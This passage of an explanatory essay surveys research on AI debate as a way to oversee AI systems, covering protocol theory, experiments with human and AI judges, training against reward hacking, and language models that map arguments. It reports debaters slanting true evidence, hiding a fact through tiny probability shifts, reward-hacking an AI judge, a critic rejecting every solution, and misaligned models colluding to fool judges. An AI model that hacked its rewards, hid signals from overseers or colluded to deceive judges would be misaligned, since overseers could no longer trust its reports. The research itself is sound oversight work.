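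An honest Alice who knows the answer to every subclaim, and can find a stable way to divide the argument, is guaranteed a minimum expected score whatever Bob does. If Alice is dishonest, Bob can keep her average score down using computing power comparable to hers, even if her argument is unstable. His work grows exponentially with the number of subclaims in a split, so splits have to be small. The rules can therefore reject a correct but delicate argument, such as a long mathematical proof, while giving no reward on average for a wrong one. Because this guarantee is an average over a range of questions, the judge may still get an individual question wrong. A July 2026 revision corrected an error in the main theorem that came from the original definition of stability.

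### How sensitive an argument may be

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) describes a protocol that removes the averaging. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob uses the argument's form to calculate how sensitive it is to errors. If the sensitivity is above an agreed limit, Alice loses at once. Otherwise, the debate continues on a subclaim that Bob draws in a weighted lottery, so he doesn't need an opinion about which subclaim is false.

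Their measure of sensitivity is equivalent to ρ. If Alice's claim is false, each draw has at least a 1-in-ρ chance of landing on another false claim, so a debate of depth five catches her with a probability of at least 1/ρ⁵. For the example, this gives:

| | All three subclaims needed | Any two of three enough |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (ρ) | 3 | 1.5 |
| Minimum chance that one debate catches a false claim | 1 in 243 | about 1 in 7.6 |
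| Debates needed for at least an even chance | 169 | 5 |

The guarantee holds for each question separately, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. The guarantee still assumes that Alice can solve the subproblems, that everyone agrees on how subclaims combine, and that the human judgment at the bottom is right.

Li and colleagues also prove that no rules can do much better on the same argument. If they can only ask questions and receive answers, an honest Bob and the judge must between them consult human judgment on the order of ρ⁵ times (ρᵈ for depth *d*). This makes the protocol "instance-optimal". Where every step is essential, though, following branches saves nothing over checking the whole map, and cleverer rules of this kind won't help. Carlsmith's argument about AI catastrophe needs all six of its premises, so it has the highest sensitivity possible with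 six premises.

An ordinary IBIS map wouldn't show the difference between the table's two columns. Its links show that an argument supports a position, but not whether the position needs that argument.

### Learning what the judge wants

A proof that a winning honest strategy exists doesn't show that training will find it. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) study debaters who start without knowing how the judge decides. After each debate they learn the verdict but never the true answer. In some of the paper's constructed cases, opposed debaters can't learn to answer correctly, while cooperating debaters learn to do so after a fixed number of mistakes.

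These cases were specially built, so they are weak evidence of how often ordinary training would fail. Cooperation would also be a risky remedy. Irving and colleagues rejected rewarding both debaters for apparent honesty because the two could agree on consistent lies.

The result about mistaken judges is more worrying. For any fixed number *d* above one, there are problems where the best learners make at most *d* mistakes with a perfect judge, but *k* wrong verdicts can force a number of mistakes proportional to *d* × *k*. In ordinary online learning, *k* wrong labels need cause only about *k* mistakes, plus a term that matters less as *k* grows. Debate can therefore magnify the errors that every human judge makes.

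### True statements and a slanted picture

*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, September 2026) argues that even when the judge reaches the correct verdict, a debater has a good deal of freedom to choose which true claims to present, how to frame them and in what order. Its example is a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. A debater could truthfully prove that it is, while picking evidence that suggests neglected maintenance caused the damage. The judge would reach the right verdict but might also blame the maintenance crew, even though nobody had debated who was at fault.

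Barnes and Christiano had encountered a simpler form of this problem, in which dishonest debaters made true claims that together gave a misleading impression of the answer. They added a question to each round about which answer the round's claims favoured overall, so that the honest debater could dispute the impression. This helps protect the verdict, but it wouldn't help the maintenance crew, because neither debater gains by correcting an impression that doesn't affect who wins.

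Holland and colleagues prove something narrower than the bridge example. They take the 2023 protocol, in which a debater reports a probability at every step, and suppose that the debater also knows a hidden yes-or-no fact. The debater shifts each report very slightly up for yes and down for no. The shifts are too small for the opponent to challenge successfully, so the debater's chance of winning hardly changes, but over many steps they reveal the fact to anyone who studies the transcript. The amount of information revealed grows with the number of steps and with the square of the shift.

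The effect in the proof is tiny. The theorem protects the debater's chances only if each shift is below 1/2,400, so the signal would need about six million steps (2,400²) to come through clearly. The theorem also concerns a transcript that reveals a fact, not one that makes a judge believe something false, and Holland and colleagues tested no judges. The mathematics therefore doesn't establish the bridge example, though it is still plausible because lawyers and journalists often slant true evidence.

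Their partial remedy lets the opponent challenge a run of reports as well as a single one. Averaging over a run exposes small shifts in the same direction, and a run four times as long exposes shifts half as large. This makes more work for the judge and catches only steady bias. It would not catch a debater who reported every probability accurately but chose the evidence selectively.

A facilitator like Dana can slant a map too, but the people in her meeting can see the whole map and object. A judge who follows one branch can't see the rest, and depends on the losing debater to say what is missing.

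## Experiments on AI debate with human and AI judges

The proofs about debate assume a perfect judge, but people and AI models make mistakes, so researchers have been testing both as judges. Many experiments compare debate with consultancy, in which a single expert, human or AI, argues for one answer and the judge can ask questions. The researchers usually assign the answer, and it is wrong half the time.

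### Stories the judge could not read

The first results were discouraging. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired professional writers to argue for two possible answers to a question about a story. The judges could also look at the story for up to five minutes. They chose correctly about 72% of the time after two rounds of argument and 75% of the time without any, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The group's earlier experiment with a single round had found no benefit either.

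In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), the judge could not see the story. The debaters, many of them from New York University's debate team, could read it and reveal short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, although a debate revealed only 3.5% of the story on average. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate's advantage disappeared (78% for debate and 80% for consultancy). GPT-4 quoted less than the human debaters and often repeated quotations it had already used.

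With more capable AI debaters, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, found a clear benefit on the same kind of story:

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| AI models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

The researchers also made the AI systems more persuasive by generating several versions of each argument and keeping the most convincing one. Judges then became more accurate in debates and less accurate in consultancies. This is encouraging because training would also make debaters more persuasive.

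These results depended on hiding the story from the judge. A judge who can't read it starts with almost no information, so debaters who have read it and have opposite interests can help just by finding the relevant passages, and a genuine quotation can settle a dispute. If the judge can read everything, the debaters can help only by improving the judge's reasoning.

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested AI judges on nine tasks, including some where only the debaters could read the source text. On those tasks, debate helped most judges, but giving them the text helped more. On tasks such as mathematics and logic, where the judge saw everything the debaters saw, debate gave weaker judges little or no advantage over answering alone.

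Debate beat consultancy on every task, but Kenton and colleagues call this a weak comparison because the consultant has to defend a wrong answer half the time. When they let the consultant choose its answer, judges were about as likely to believe a wrong answer as a right one. Judges noticed wrong answers much more often in a debate.

A person supervising a very capable AI system may have all the relevant documents and still be unable to follow its reasoning. The experiments with hidden stories give little evidence about that case.

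### 507 people and ten unfamiliar topics

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) hid no information from their judges. They chose ten scientific and technical topics that few people know much about, such as supersonic airliners, and recruited 507 paid participants through the website Prolific. About half started with a false general belief, for instance that supersonic airliners had never existed. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman and colleagues (2025) had also recorded judges' beliefs before showing them a debate.

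In the main condition, each person chose between two statements, read one debate about them and chose again. One choice was whether American policy in the 1970s had restricted an existing market for supersonic flight or merely supported exploratory research. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued opposite sides, each taking three turns of up to 100 words, so a debate was at most 600 words long.

| | Right before | Right after | *p*, corrected for multiple tests |
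|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | 1.0 |
| Debate, then a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% | 1.0 |
| Majority vote after debate | 43.1% | 62.5% | 0.028 |
| Vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | 0.028 |

In the first row, 38 of the 92 people answered correctly before the debate and 53 did after it. Chance alone would rarely produce a change this large. But guessing between two answers would give about 50%, and the final score of 57.6% has a margin of error of about ten points either way, so that score alone is hard to distinguish from guessing.

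The debate group also started well below 50% accuracy. If its members had only doubted their first answers and then guessed at random, their accuracy would have risen to about 50%, and that rise would account for more than half of the actual gain. The consultancy group started ten points higher, so it could not have improved this way. The results are therefore better evidence that debate made people doubt their wrong answers than that it led them to the correct ones.

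In the third row, people read a debate on one question and then answered a different one on the same topic. Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit carried over, since this group's final score was close to the main group's. But the rise from 50.6% to 58.4% was not statistically significant, and the true difference between the two groups' final scores could plausibly be up to 15 points in one direction or 13 in the other.

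For the last two rows, Carro and colleagues turned answers they had already collected into group decisions, either by simple majority or by weighting each vote by the judge's confidence. In the weighted vote, a judge who reported 90% confidence could outvote two who reported 40%. Weighting produced the best human score in the study, 65.3%. But individual judges in the same pool were right about 61% of the time after the debate, so the simple majority improved on them by about one percentage point and the weighted vote by about four.

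Weighting answers by confidence helps because more confident judges were somewhat more likely to be right. Answers given with at least 85% confidence were correct 75% of the time, but they made up only 28% of all answers. Discussion did not improve accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2% in a condition where small groups discussed the debate for three to ten minutes with a neutral coordinator.

### When an AI judge benefits

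Results for AI judges varied by model. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4% after reading the debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a change just short of statistical significance. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

Carro and colleagues conclude that debate is promising for human supervisors and doubtful for weaker AI supervisors. That matches who improved, since people's accuracy rose and Claude Sonnet 4's fell. Claude was still right far more often, though, because it knew more about the topics to begin with. On these questions, asking GPT-5.2 would have worked better than showing 92 people a debate.

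*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for the mixed results. One AI model solved a programming problem or a visual puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was right. The judge saw the problem and everything the other two wrote. The study compared this with a consultancy in which the model defended its own solution, so no model had to argue for something it would otherwise have called false.

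They scored judges by macro-F1, which averages a judge's F1 score for right answers with the F1 score for wrong answers. The F1 score for right answers is the harmonic mean of two shares: the share of the judge's "right" labels that are correct, and the share of right answers that the judge labels "right". If 65% of the answers were right, a judge who accepted all of them would have an accuracy of 65% but a macro-F1 of only about 39%.

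Debate raised macro-F1 by 7 to 16 points for three of the five pairs of models and made no difference for the other two. It helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. In the two pairs that didn't benefit, judges checked much less themselves once a critic had spoken. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish a rule. In June they added mathematics problems, and in *When does debate help a weak judge?* they describe the condition more simply, as a minimum level of ability in the judge.

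### Training a model against a critic

Debate is meant as a training method, but most of these experiments used models without training them to debate. Arnesen, Rein and Michael did train debaters in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), again on questions about stories hidden from the judge. In 2026, two teams trained debaters on mathematics problems with nothing hidden from the judge.

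Both teams were interested in reward hacking, where a model learns to get high scores without doing the task well. The risk is greater when another AI model gives the scores, because convincing the judge may be easier than solving the problem.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a model comparable to Gemini 2.5 Flash, using a weaker model as the judge. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge supplies the rewards.) The model played both sides, writing a solution as Alice and criticising it as Bob. The judge then voted eight times, and each side's reward was its share of the votes, so six votes for Alice gave her 0.75 and Bob 0.25. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only for measurement.

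Without Bob, accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then fell, while the judge's scores kept rising. Alice had learned to influence the judge by non-mathematical means, and the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With Bob, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed 45% of the gap (2.1 of 4.7 points) between training with an AI judge alone and training on the correct answers.

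The two-point gain is small, and Kenton and colleagues (2026) admit that their statistics overstate its certainty by treating repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. The stability is more useful, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

The result also depended on limiting Bob to between 50 and 150 words. In early trials without a limit, Bob won almost every debate, largely because the judge was biased towards long criticisms. But a short limit may prevent Bob from explaining a subtle error.

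In *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) used smaller models and easier problems, and saw the critic exploit the judge more severely. The solver's accuracy rose, and with a weak judge it ended higher than under consultancy but lower than under training on the correct answers. But the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions, because the critic had learned to condemn every solution in forceful language. The critic was rewarded for every rejection, whether or not the solution was wrong, and it had the last word.

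The solver improved even though its judge got worse, which can happen as long as the judge still accepts correct solutions more often than wrong ones. Suppose the judge accepts only 20% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones. Correct solutions still earn four times as much reward on average, so training still favors them. Wells and colleagues warn against reading much into the result because they plotted runs from a single random seed and had worked harder on the instructions for debate than on those for consultancy.

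Both teams found that having a critic improved the solver's work, but it is less clear that the critic needs to become skilled. In *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*, Gould and colleagues (2026) imitated training by generating up to 20 solutions to a coding problem and keeping the one that did best with the judge. This selection lowered accuracy without a critic and raised it with one. Selecting for better criticism as well brought no significant further gain, though they used only ten problems. Kenton and colleagues (2026), however, found that an untrained critic helped little or not at all.

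### What the judges had in front of them

Nearly all of these judges read prose, and none of the experiments tested an argument map. Carro's participants saw at most two columns of short arguments, with no list of claims and no links showing which reply answered which point.

Michael and colleagues came closest to giving human judges a layout aid. A panel beside the transcript listed the quotations in the order they appeared in the story, which helped judges in long debates see how the passages fitted together. But the panel did not group the quotations by the claim they supported, and the researchers did not test the debates without it.

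Their analysis of mistakes gives some idea of what a map could do. Judges chose wrongly in about two dozen of the human debates. In 38% of these the judge had missed a clear argument from the honest debater, and in 21% a debater had failed to respond to the other side. A map might have exposed both problems. However, in 46% the honest debater had left out important evidence, which no layout can supply, and only 4% were hard for an attentive judge to follow. (A debate could have more than one fault.)

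Kenton and colleagues (2026) asked Alice to write her solution as short numbered steps so that an AI judge could check them one at a time. Accuracy peaked lower than with free prose and then fell faster. They suspect the format took effort away from the mathematics, which would resemble the cognitive overhead that designers experienced with QOC. But this test had no Bob, and numbered steps are probably most useful when an opponent can say which one is wrong.

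Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tested prover–estimator debate, a protocol that works through an argument claim by claim. They trained AI models to use it on long texts with checkable answers, and it consistently failed to produce truthful reasoning. The models either exploited weaknesses in the estimator or settled into exchanges that conveyed nothing useful. Dividing an argument into claims evidently doesn't prevent exploitation by itself, though the failure may be due as much to the models or the training as to the protocol.

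*Limited verification can hurt debate oversight*, a forum post about a debate experiment, describes some researchers' hope that a judge could sometimes assess an argument by its logical form when its individual claims are too obscure to assess. An argument map would be a natural way to present that form, but the experiment varied the judge's knowledge and ability, not the layout of the arguments.

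The debates may also have been too short for a map to help. Carro's ran to 600 words at most, and Michael's averaged about 1,000. Extra rounds made no significant difference in the 2024 experiments on nine tasks, and Elasky and colleagues found that nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement. A rebuttal helped in Kenton and colleagues' (2026) training runs only after they had deliberately weakened the judge. If one objection provides most of the benefit, the map has only about two items, too few to need a diagram.

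A direct test would be fairly cheap because Carro and colleagues have published their data, including 200 debates. Researchers could redraw these debates as maps, then give the maps to half of a new group of judges and the prose to the other half. They would need about 360 people in each half, roughly four times as many as in Carro's main condition, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 58% to 68%. Longer debates would make the test more informative.

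### Paid judges and working laboratories

The human experiments show that strangers can judge a short debate without learning a notation, which is an advantage over IBIS and QOC. They don't show that people would adopt the method on their own, because the judges, like McCall's physician, were hired to use it. Carro's participants each judged one debate for payment, and Khan's judges were paid annotators.

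It would be much stronger evidence if a laboratory used debate to train its products or review their work, but none of these teams reports that any laboratory does. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a post accompanying the Google DeepMind paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton present debate as continuing research. They expect developers to use current models to reward the next generation, and they want to extend debate to tasks without an answer key, but they don't say that Google trains any released model this way. Wells and colleagues suggest only that laboratories may want to use their best models as judges. The lack of reports is weak evidence that laboratories don't use debate, since companies rarely publish their training methods in full.

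The cost of extra training is one obstacle. To keep training stable, the DeepMind team cut the learning rate to a quarter of its usual value and used half of each batch of examples to train Bob, which slowed progress. But the company that pays for the extra training would also get the better model.

If a laboratory adopted debate for training, hardly anyone would read the debates. Brown-Cohen and Kenton envision people designing the rules and auditing the results while an AI model does the judging. They also suggest that a developer could occasionally run a full debate afterwards to catch bad behaviour, but only if the models had trained on debate first, because models that were already misaligned might cooperate to fool the judge.

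People currently oversee AI systems mostly without an opposing debater. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes the usual situation as one person deciding whether to accept one model's answer. This setup has the same form as consultancy, which did not improve the accuracy of Carro's participants.

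## What language models change: drawing, reading and checking maps

AI models usually give advice in prose, and the judges in the debate experiments got prose too. But language models can also turn prose into an argument map, a task researchers call argument mining. Shipman and Marshall wanted this kind of help from software in 1999.

### From talk to map

*An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining* (Pirozelli, Rocha and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that sends a language model a series of narrow requests, because models often lose track of the overall structure when they draw a whole map at once. The five remarks about the file format can illustrate these requests.

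The model first splits the text into separate claims and drops anything that isn't part of the argument. It then merges claims that repeat or continue one another. Ben's complaint about commas and Chloe's "JSON doesn't have that problem" overlap, for example, so the model has to either merge them or keep them separate. Next it rewrites each claim so that it makes sense alone. Chloe's claim becomes "Commas in the notes field do no harm in JSON."

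The model then identifies the main conclusion and looks for claims that support or attack it. It repeats the search for each claim it finds, then tries to place any that are left over. The program could not handle arguments that leave the conclusion unstated. The five remarks contain two rival proposals and no conclusion, so somebody would have to supply the question, as the mapper did with issue 1.

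Optional steps add two distinctions that IBIS lacks. Linked premises support a conclusion only when taken together. Ben's objection to JSON needs both "finance will read the files" and "finance can't easily open JSON", so linking them would keep the condition that the IBIS map lost. An undercut accepts a claim but denies that the conclusion follows from it. Ana's "That's only quoting, we can fix that" is an undercut because she accepts that commas break the file but not that this rules out CSV. In a meeting, these distinctions would have given people even more classifying to do when they already had too much.

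### How often the maps are right

Pirozelli and colleagues tested their program on 42 short arguments from a textbook whose author had diagrammed them. *Swiss4Arg* (Conrad, Rezkellah and colleagues, 2026) used the arguments for and against 53 proposals in Switzerland's official voting brochures. *ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on 46 tasks, and the table below includes GPT-4.1's scores on two of them. An F1 score combines the share of a program's answers that are right with the share of the right answers it finds. A perfect score is 1.

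| Step | Test | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting | Textbook arguments, ignoring small differences in wording | F1 0.76 |
| Splitting | Texts from the web, requiring an exact match (GPT-4.1) | F1 0.21 |
| Classifying | Swiss brochures (GPT-5.4) | 60% right |
| Linking | Textbook arguments | 81% right |
| Linking | Swiss brochures, requiring the right type and target (GPT-5.4) | 43% right |
| Merging | Rating how similar two arguments are (GPT-4.1) | F1 0.44 |

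Both linking scores exclude material on which an earlier step had failed, so a finished map would contain more errors than the scores reflect. Scores also fall on longer texts. On student essays, which are much longer than the textbook arguments, Pirozelli and colleagues got an F1 of only 0.004 for links when the program split the text itself. This is partly because the test required an exact match, so a claim that began one word early counted as wrong, and so did every link to it. When people split the text, the score rose to 0.23.

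Debate between models can help link claims if used sparingly. In *From Argument Components to Graphs* (2026), models debated how pairs of claims in student essays were related. Debating only selected pairs gave the best result of any method that needed no training, but debating every pair did worse than one of the simpler methods.

The classification score looks especially poor because a program that called every segment of the Swiss brochures a premise would have been correct about 62% of the time. But SwissBERT, a much smaller model, reached 87% after training on the annotators' labels. GPT-5.4 probably did poorly in part because it had only a description of the categories, not the labels that showed how these annotators distinguished claims from premises.

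The annotators didn't fully agree on that distinction either. Conrad and colleagues had twelve students label the brochures, three in each of the country's four languages. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.55 for the type of each segment and 0.62 for its links. All twelve chose the same type for only about 30% of segments, and most disagreements were about claims and premises.

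This is less serious than it sounds, because even if each student had independently matched the majority 90% of the time, all twelve would have agreed on only 28% of segments (0.9¹²). But the answer key is just the majority's opinion, so a program that matches it 90% of the time may be about as good as a person, and the other 10% may not all be mistakes.

The best models of late 2026 are newer than these and probably do better. However, all the figures come from texts written to be clear. Conversation is probably harder to map, since people interrupt one another and say "that" without making clear what it refers to.

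### An answer that a person can contest

A model can also build a map of its own reasons. In *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2024), a model checks a claim by writing one argument for it and one against it, and can add arguments for and against each of those. It then scores each argument from 0 to 1. A fixed formula, rather than the model, combines the scores, and the system calls the claim true if the result is above 0.5.

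Suppose the claim is "The export should use JSON" and its own starting score is *b*. The supporting arguments have a combined strength *S* and the attacking ones *A*. The result is

- *b* + (1 − *b*)(*S* − *A*) if support is stronger, or
- *b* − *b*(*A* − *S*) if attack is stronger.

Two arguments on the same side, with strengths *v* and *w*, combine to 1 − (1 − *v*)(1 − *w*).

In this example, the model scores "JSON can hold nested records" at 0.6 and "Finance staff cannot easily open JSON in Excel" at 0.8, and the claim starts at a neutral 0.5. The first row below shows the result, and each of the other rows changes one thing from the first.

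| | Support | Attack | Result | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.40 | No |
| Ben learns that finance will rarely read the files and cuts the attack to 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.65 | Yes |
| The model lists the nested-records argument twice in different words | 0.84 | 0.8 | 0.52 | Yes |
| The model starts the claim at 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.56 | Yes |

Freedman and colleagues had corrections like Ben's in mind. In one of their examples, the system wrongly labelled a claim false because of a fallacious argument against it, and cutting that argument's score from 0.9 to 0.5 reversed the answer. They prove that raising a supporting argument's score can never lower the claim's resulting score, whereas someone who objects in an ordinary chat can't be sure how the model will respond. But the proof covers only the direction of the change, so a user who is wrong about finance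 can reverse a correct answer just as easily.

The third row shows why duplicate arguments need to be merged. The formula treats the repeated argument as a new one, so the answer changes without any new information. *MArgE* (2025) extends the method to several models working on the same claim, which probably makes repetition more likely.

The last row points to a more basic limit. GPT-4o judged 85% of 500 medical claims correctly when asked directly, and up to 83% with the argument graph. When every claim started at 0.5, so that only the arguments counted, accuracy fell to between 74% and 76%. Much of the model's knowledge was evidently in its starting scores, which the graph doesn't explain. The graph therefore shows exactly how the system calculated its answer, but only part of why that answer is usually right. Freedman and colleagues planned to test the system on human users but had not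 yet done so.

### The six causes again

AI affects the six causes of abandonment very differently:

| Cause | What AI does to it | What people still have to do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Cognitive overhead | Moves most of it to the model | Correct the draft |
| 2. Premature structure | Removes most of it | Keep track of changing maps |
| 3. Unequal benefit | Shrinks it and moves it to whoever checks | Check a record for someone else's benefit |
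| 4. Structure that doesn't travel | Removes most of it | Decide whether they need the map at all |
| 5. Tacit knowledge | Leaves it | Put their reasons into words |
| 6. Reluctance to leave a record | Leaves it, or makes it worse | Decide what to say on the record |

The model now does the dividing, classifying, naming and linking that caused the cognitive overhead. It does this well for short written arguments. Two people rated the textbook maps from 1 to 3, and the averages were 2.96 for completeness and 2.92 for adding nothing that the text didn't support. But if 81% of links are right, a map with twelve links, like the one of the file-format conversation, will typically have two or three wrong links that somebody has to find.

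A model can avoid imposing structure too early by waiting until people have finished and then working from the text, as Shipman and Marshall recommended. It can also redraw the map when the discussion moves on. But the maps varied considerably between runs, so a colleague who has learned one version may not recognise the next.

The engineer in the invented example needed 30 minutes to record a decision. If a model drafts the record and she spends five minutes checking it, she spends about eight hours a year on records instead of about 50. The team now comes out ahead even if the record answers only 41% of a later reader's questions, since that reader still saves about 25 minutes on average. She still gets nothing for her five minutes, so Grudin's problem is smaller but remains. Leaving the checking to the later engineer would take less time overall, because only one record in five is ever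 read, but he wasn't in the room when the decision was made and can't tell whether the draft is right.

The groups at NCR who wanted prose could now have it, because a model can turn a map into a paragraph as easily as the reverse. The response to the Habermas Machine's drafts suggests that people accept such prose. But if a colleague can ask a model why the team chose CSV and get an answer straight from the transcript, she may never need the map. Freedman and colleagues also found no general gain in accuracy from the argument graph, so a map is worth making only if it lets people see and dispute the reasons.

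Tacit knowledge is much harder to capture, because a model can only work from what people have said or written. It can guess at unstated reasons, and a draft map might help someone recognise their own thinking, as McCall's tapes helped his student. But the student had talked aloud for weeks, which most designers don't do.

AI may well make people more reluctant to leave a record. An IBIS mapper wrote down a few claims and left out the rest, but automatic mapping needs a transcript, which includes every complaint and half-serious remark. Staff who stopped reporting problems because a program forwarded their reports to the chief executive would probably also be careful in a meeting that software was transcribing. This is a guess based on older cases, because the accuracy tests used published texts that nobody minded sharing.

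### Reading, checking and caring

A language model can now record the argument, which may always have been most of the work in mapping. People must still read the map, check it and care what it contains.

Scientific research gives some idea of what happens when AI speeds up one stage of a job. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 600 scientists, who reported saving nearly seven hours a week by using AI. But the bottlenecks in their work had moved to later stages, such as physical experiments and validation. *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Hall) says that about 44% of the scientists reported this shift, and 41% had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. Of those who saved time, 89% spent more than a tenth of the saved time checking AI output, and 46% spent more than a quarter.

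These figures only partly support the objection. More than half of the scientists who saved time spent no more than a quarter of it on checking, so they kept at least three-quarters. For a saving of seven hours, that means at most an hour and three-quarters of checking. The survey used online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users, and it did not cover argument maps. The scientists also had a much stronger reason to check than a designer checking a map for an unknown colleague, because they wanted to use the results themselves.

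People don't question everything a model gives them. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed the ChatGPT messages of 1,819 academic scientists. The scientists followed up on the output after about a third of their requests, and did so more often when the task needed more expertise. Some presumably checked other answers in a book or a laboratory, which the messages wouldn't show.

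Reading may be a bigger obstacle than checking. An hour of talk as dense as the file-format conversation would produce more than 2,300 nodes. At five seconds a node, reading the map would take over three hours. A model can merge and omit nodes to shorten the map, but then the reader has to trust the model's choices.

People are unlikely to read maps of their meetings routinely. They are more likely to open one when they have a particular question, as the designers in Karsenty's study did, or when a decision is about to go against them.

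### A tidy map of a weak argument

In one of the textbook examples in Pirozelli and colleagues, a speaker argues that a college teacher will have to pass every student, because students who fail would leave and the board doesn't want to lose their fees. The program added two premises that the speaker had not stated: that a board in this position will take steps to stop students failing, and that the teacher has to do what the board wants.

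The argument has a large gap without these premises but looks complete with them. The diagram improves on the original by showing them in grey, so a careful reader can see exactly what to dispute, but a hasty reader sees only eight numbered statements joined by arrows. Raters gave the added premises 2.86 out of 3, but they were judging whether the premises suited the argument, not whether they were true.

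Numbers can mislead in the same way. A result of 0.52 looks like a measurement even when it depends on a model listing one argument twice.

The Nimrod safety case suggests that a well-organised argument can reassure people who should be worried, but we can't tell from one accident how much the format contributed.

A direct experiment would give people sound and flawed arguments, some as prose and some as maps, and ask which they accept. Suppose readers of prose accept 70% of the sound arguments and 40% of the flawed ones, while readers of maps accept 80% and 55%. The map readers would be convinced more often, but they would be worse at telling sound arguments from flawed ones, because the gap between their acceptance rates is 25 points rather than 30. An experiment that used only sound arguments would not reveal this. Training might change the result, as the Princeton seminar suggests.

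### Predictions for the end of 2028

There is perhaps a 65% chance that at least one large AI company will report using debate to train a released model, with a critic rewarded for finding the model's errors and another model as judge. The chance is this high because the company that pays for the training also benefits from it, and nobody has to read the debates. The prediction fails if no company has reported this by then, even if one has done it secretly. We would learn more if companies tried it and found that a better judge without a critic worked as well for the same money.

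People who check AI output for a living will seldom read a debate when they have a choice, because it adds reading to a job that already consists of reading. If a company offers a debate with every output and publishes usage figures after six months, there is about a 75% chance that reviewers will have opened the debate for fewer than a quarter of their decisions. For debates under 1,000 words, an argument map will probably raise reviewers' accuracy by less than five percentage points over the same debate in prose.

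Language models will draw many maps of the disagreement about AI risk, because drawing one now takes little effort. But given what happened to Arbital, it is about 85% likely that no such map will still have ten unpaid researchers on each side correcting it six months after it appears. If somebody does pay opposed researchers to map their dispute with a good facilitator, the gap between their median forecasts should shrink by less than a quarter. In the 2023 study, it shrank by about a fifth. If it shrank by more than half, the earlier projects probably failed because too little work went into them, and tacit judgment was a smaller obstacle than it seemed.
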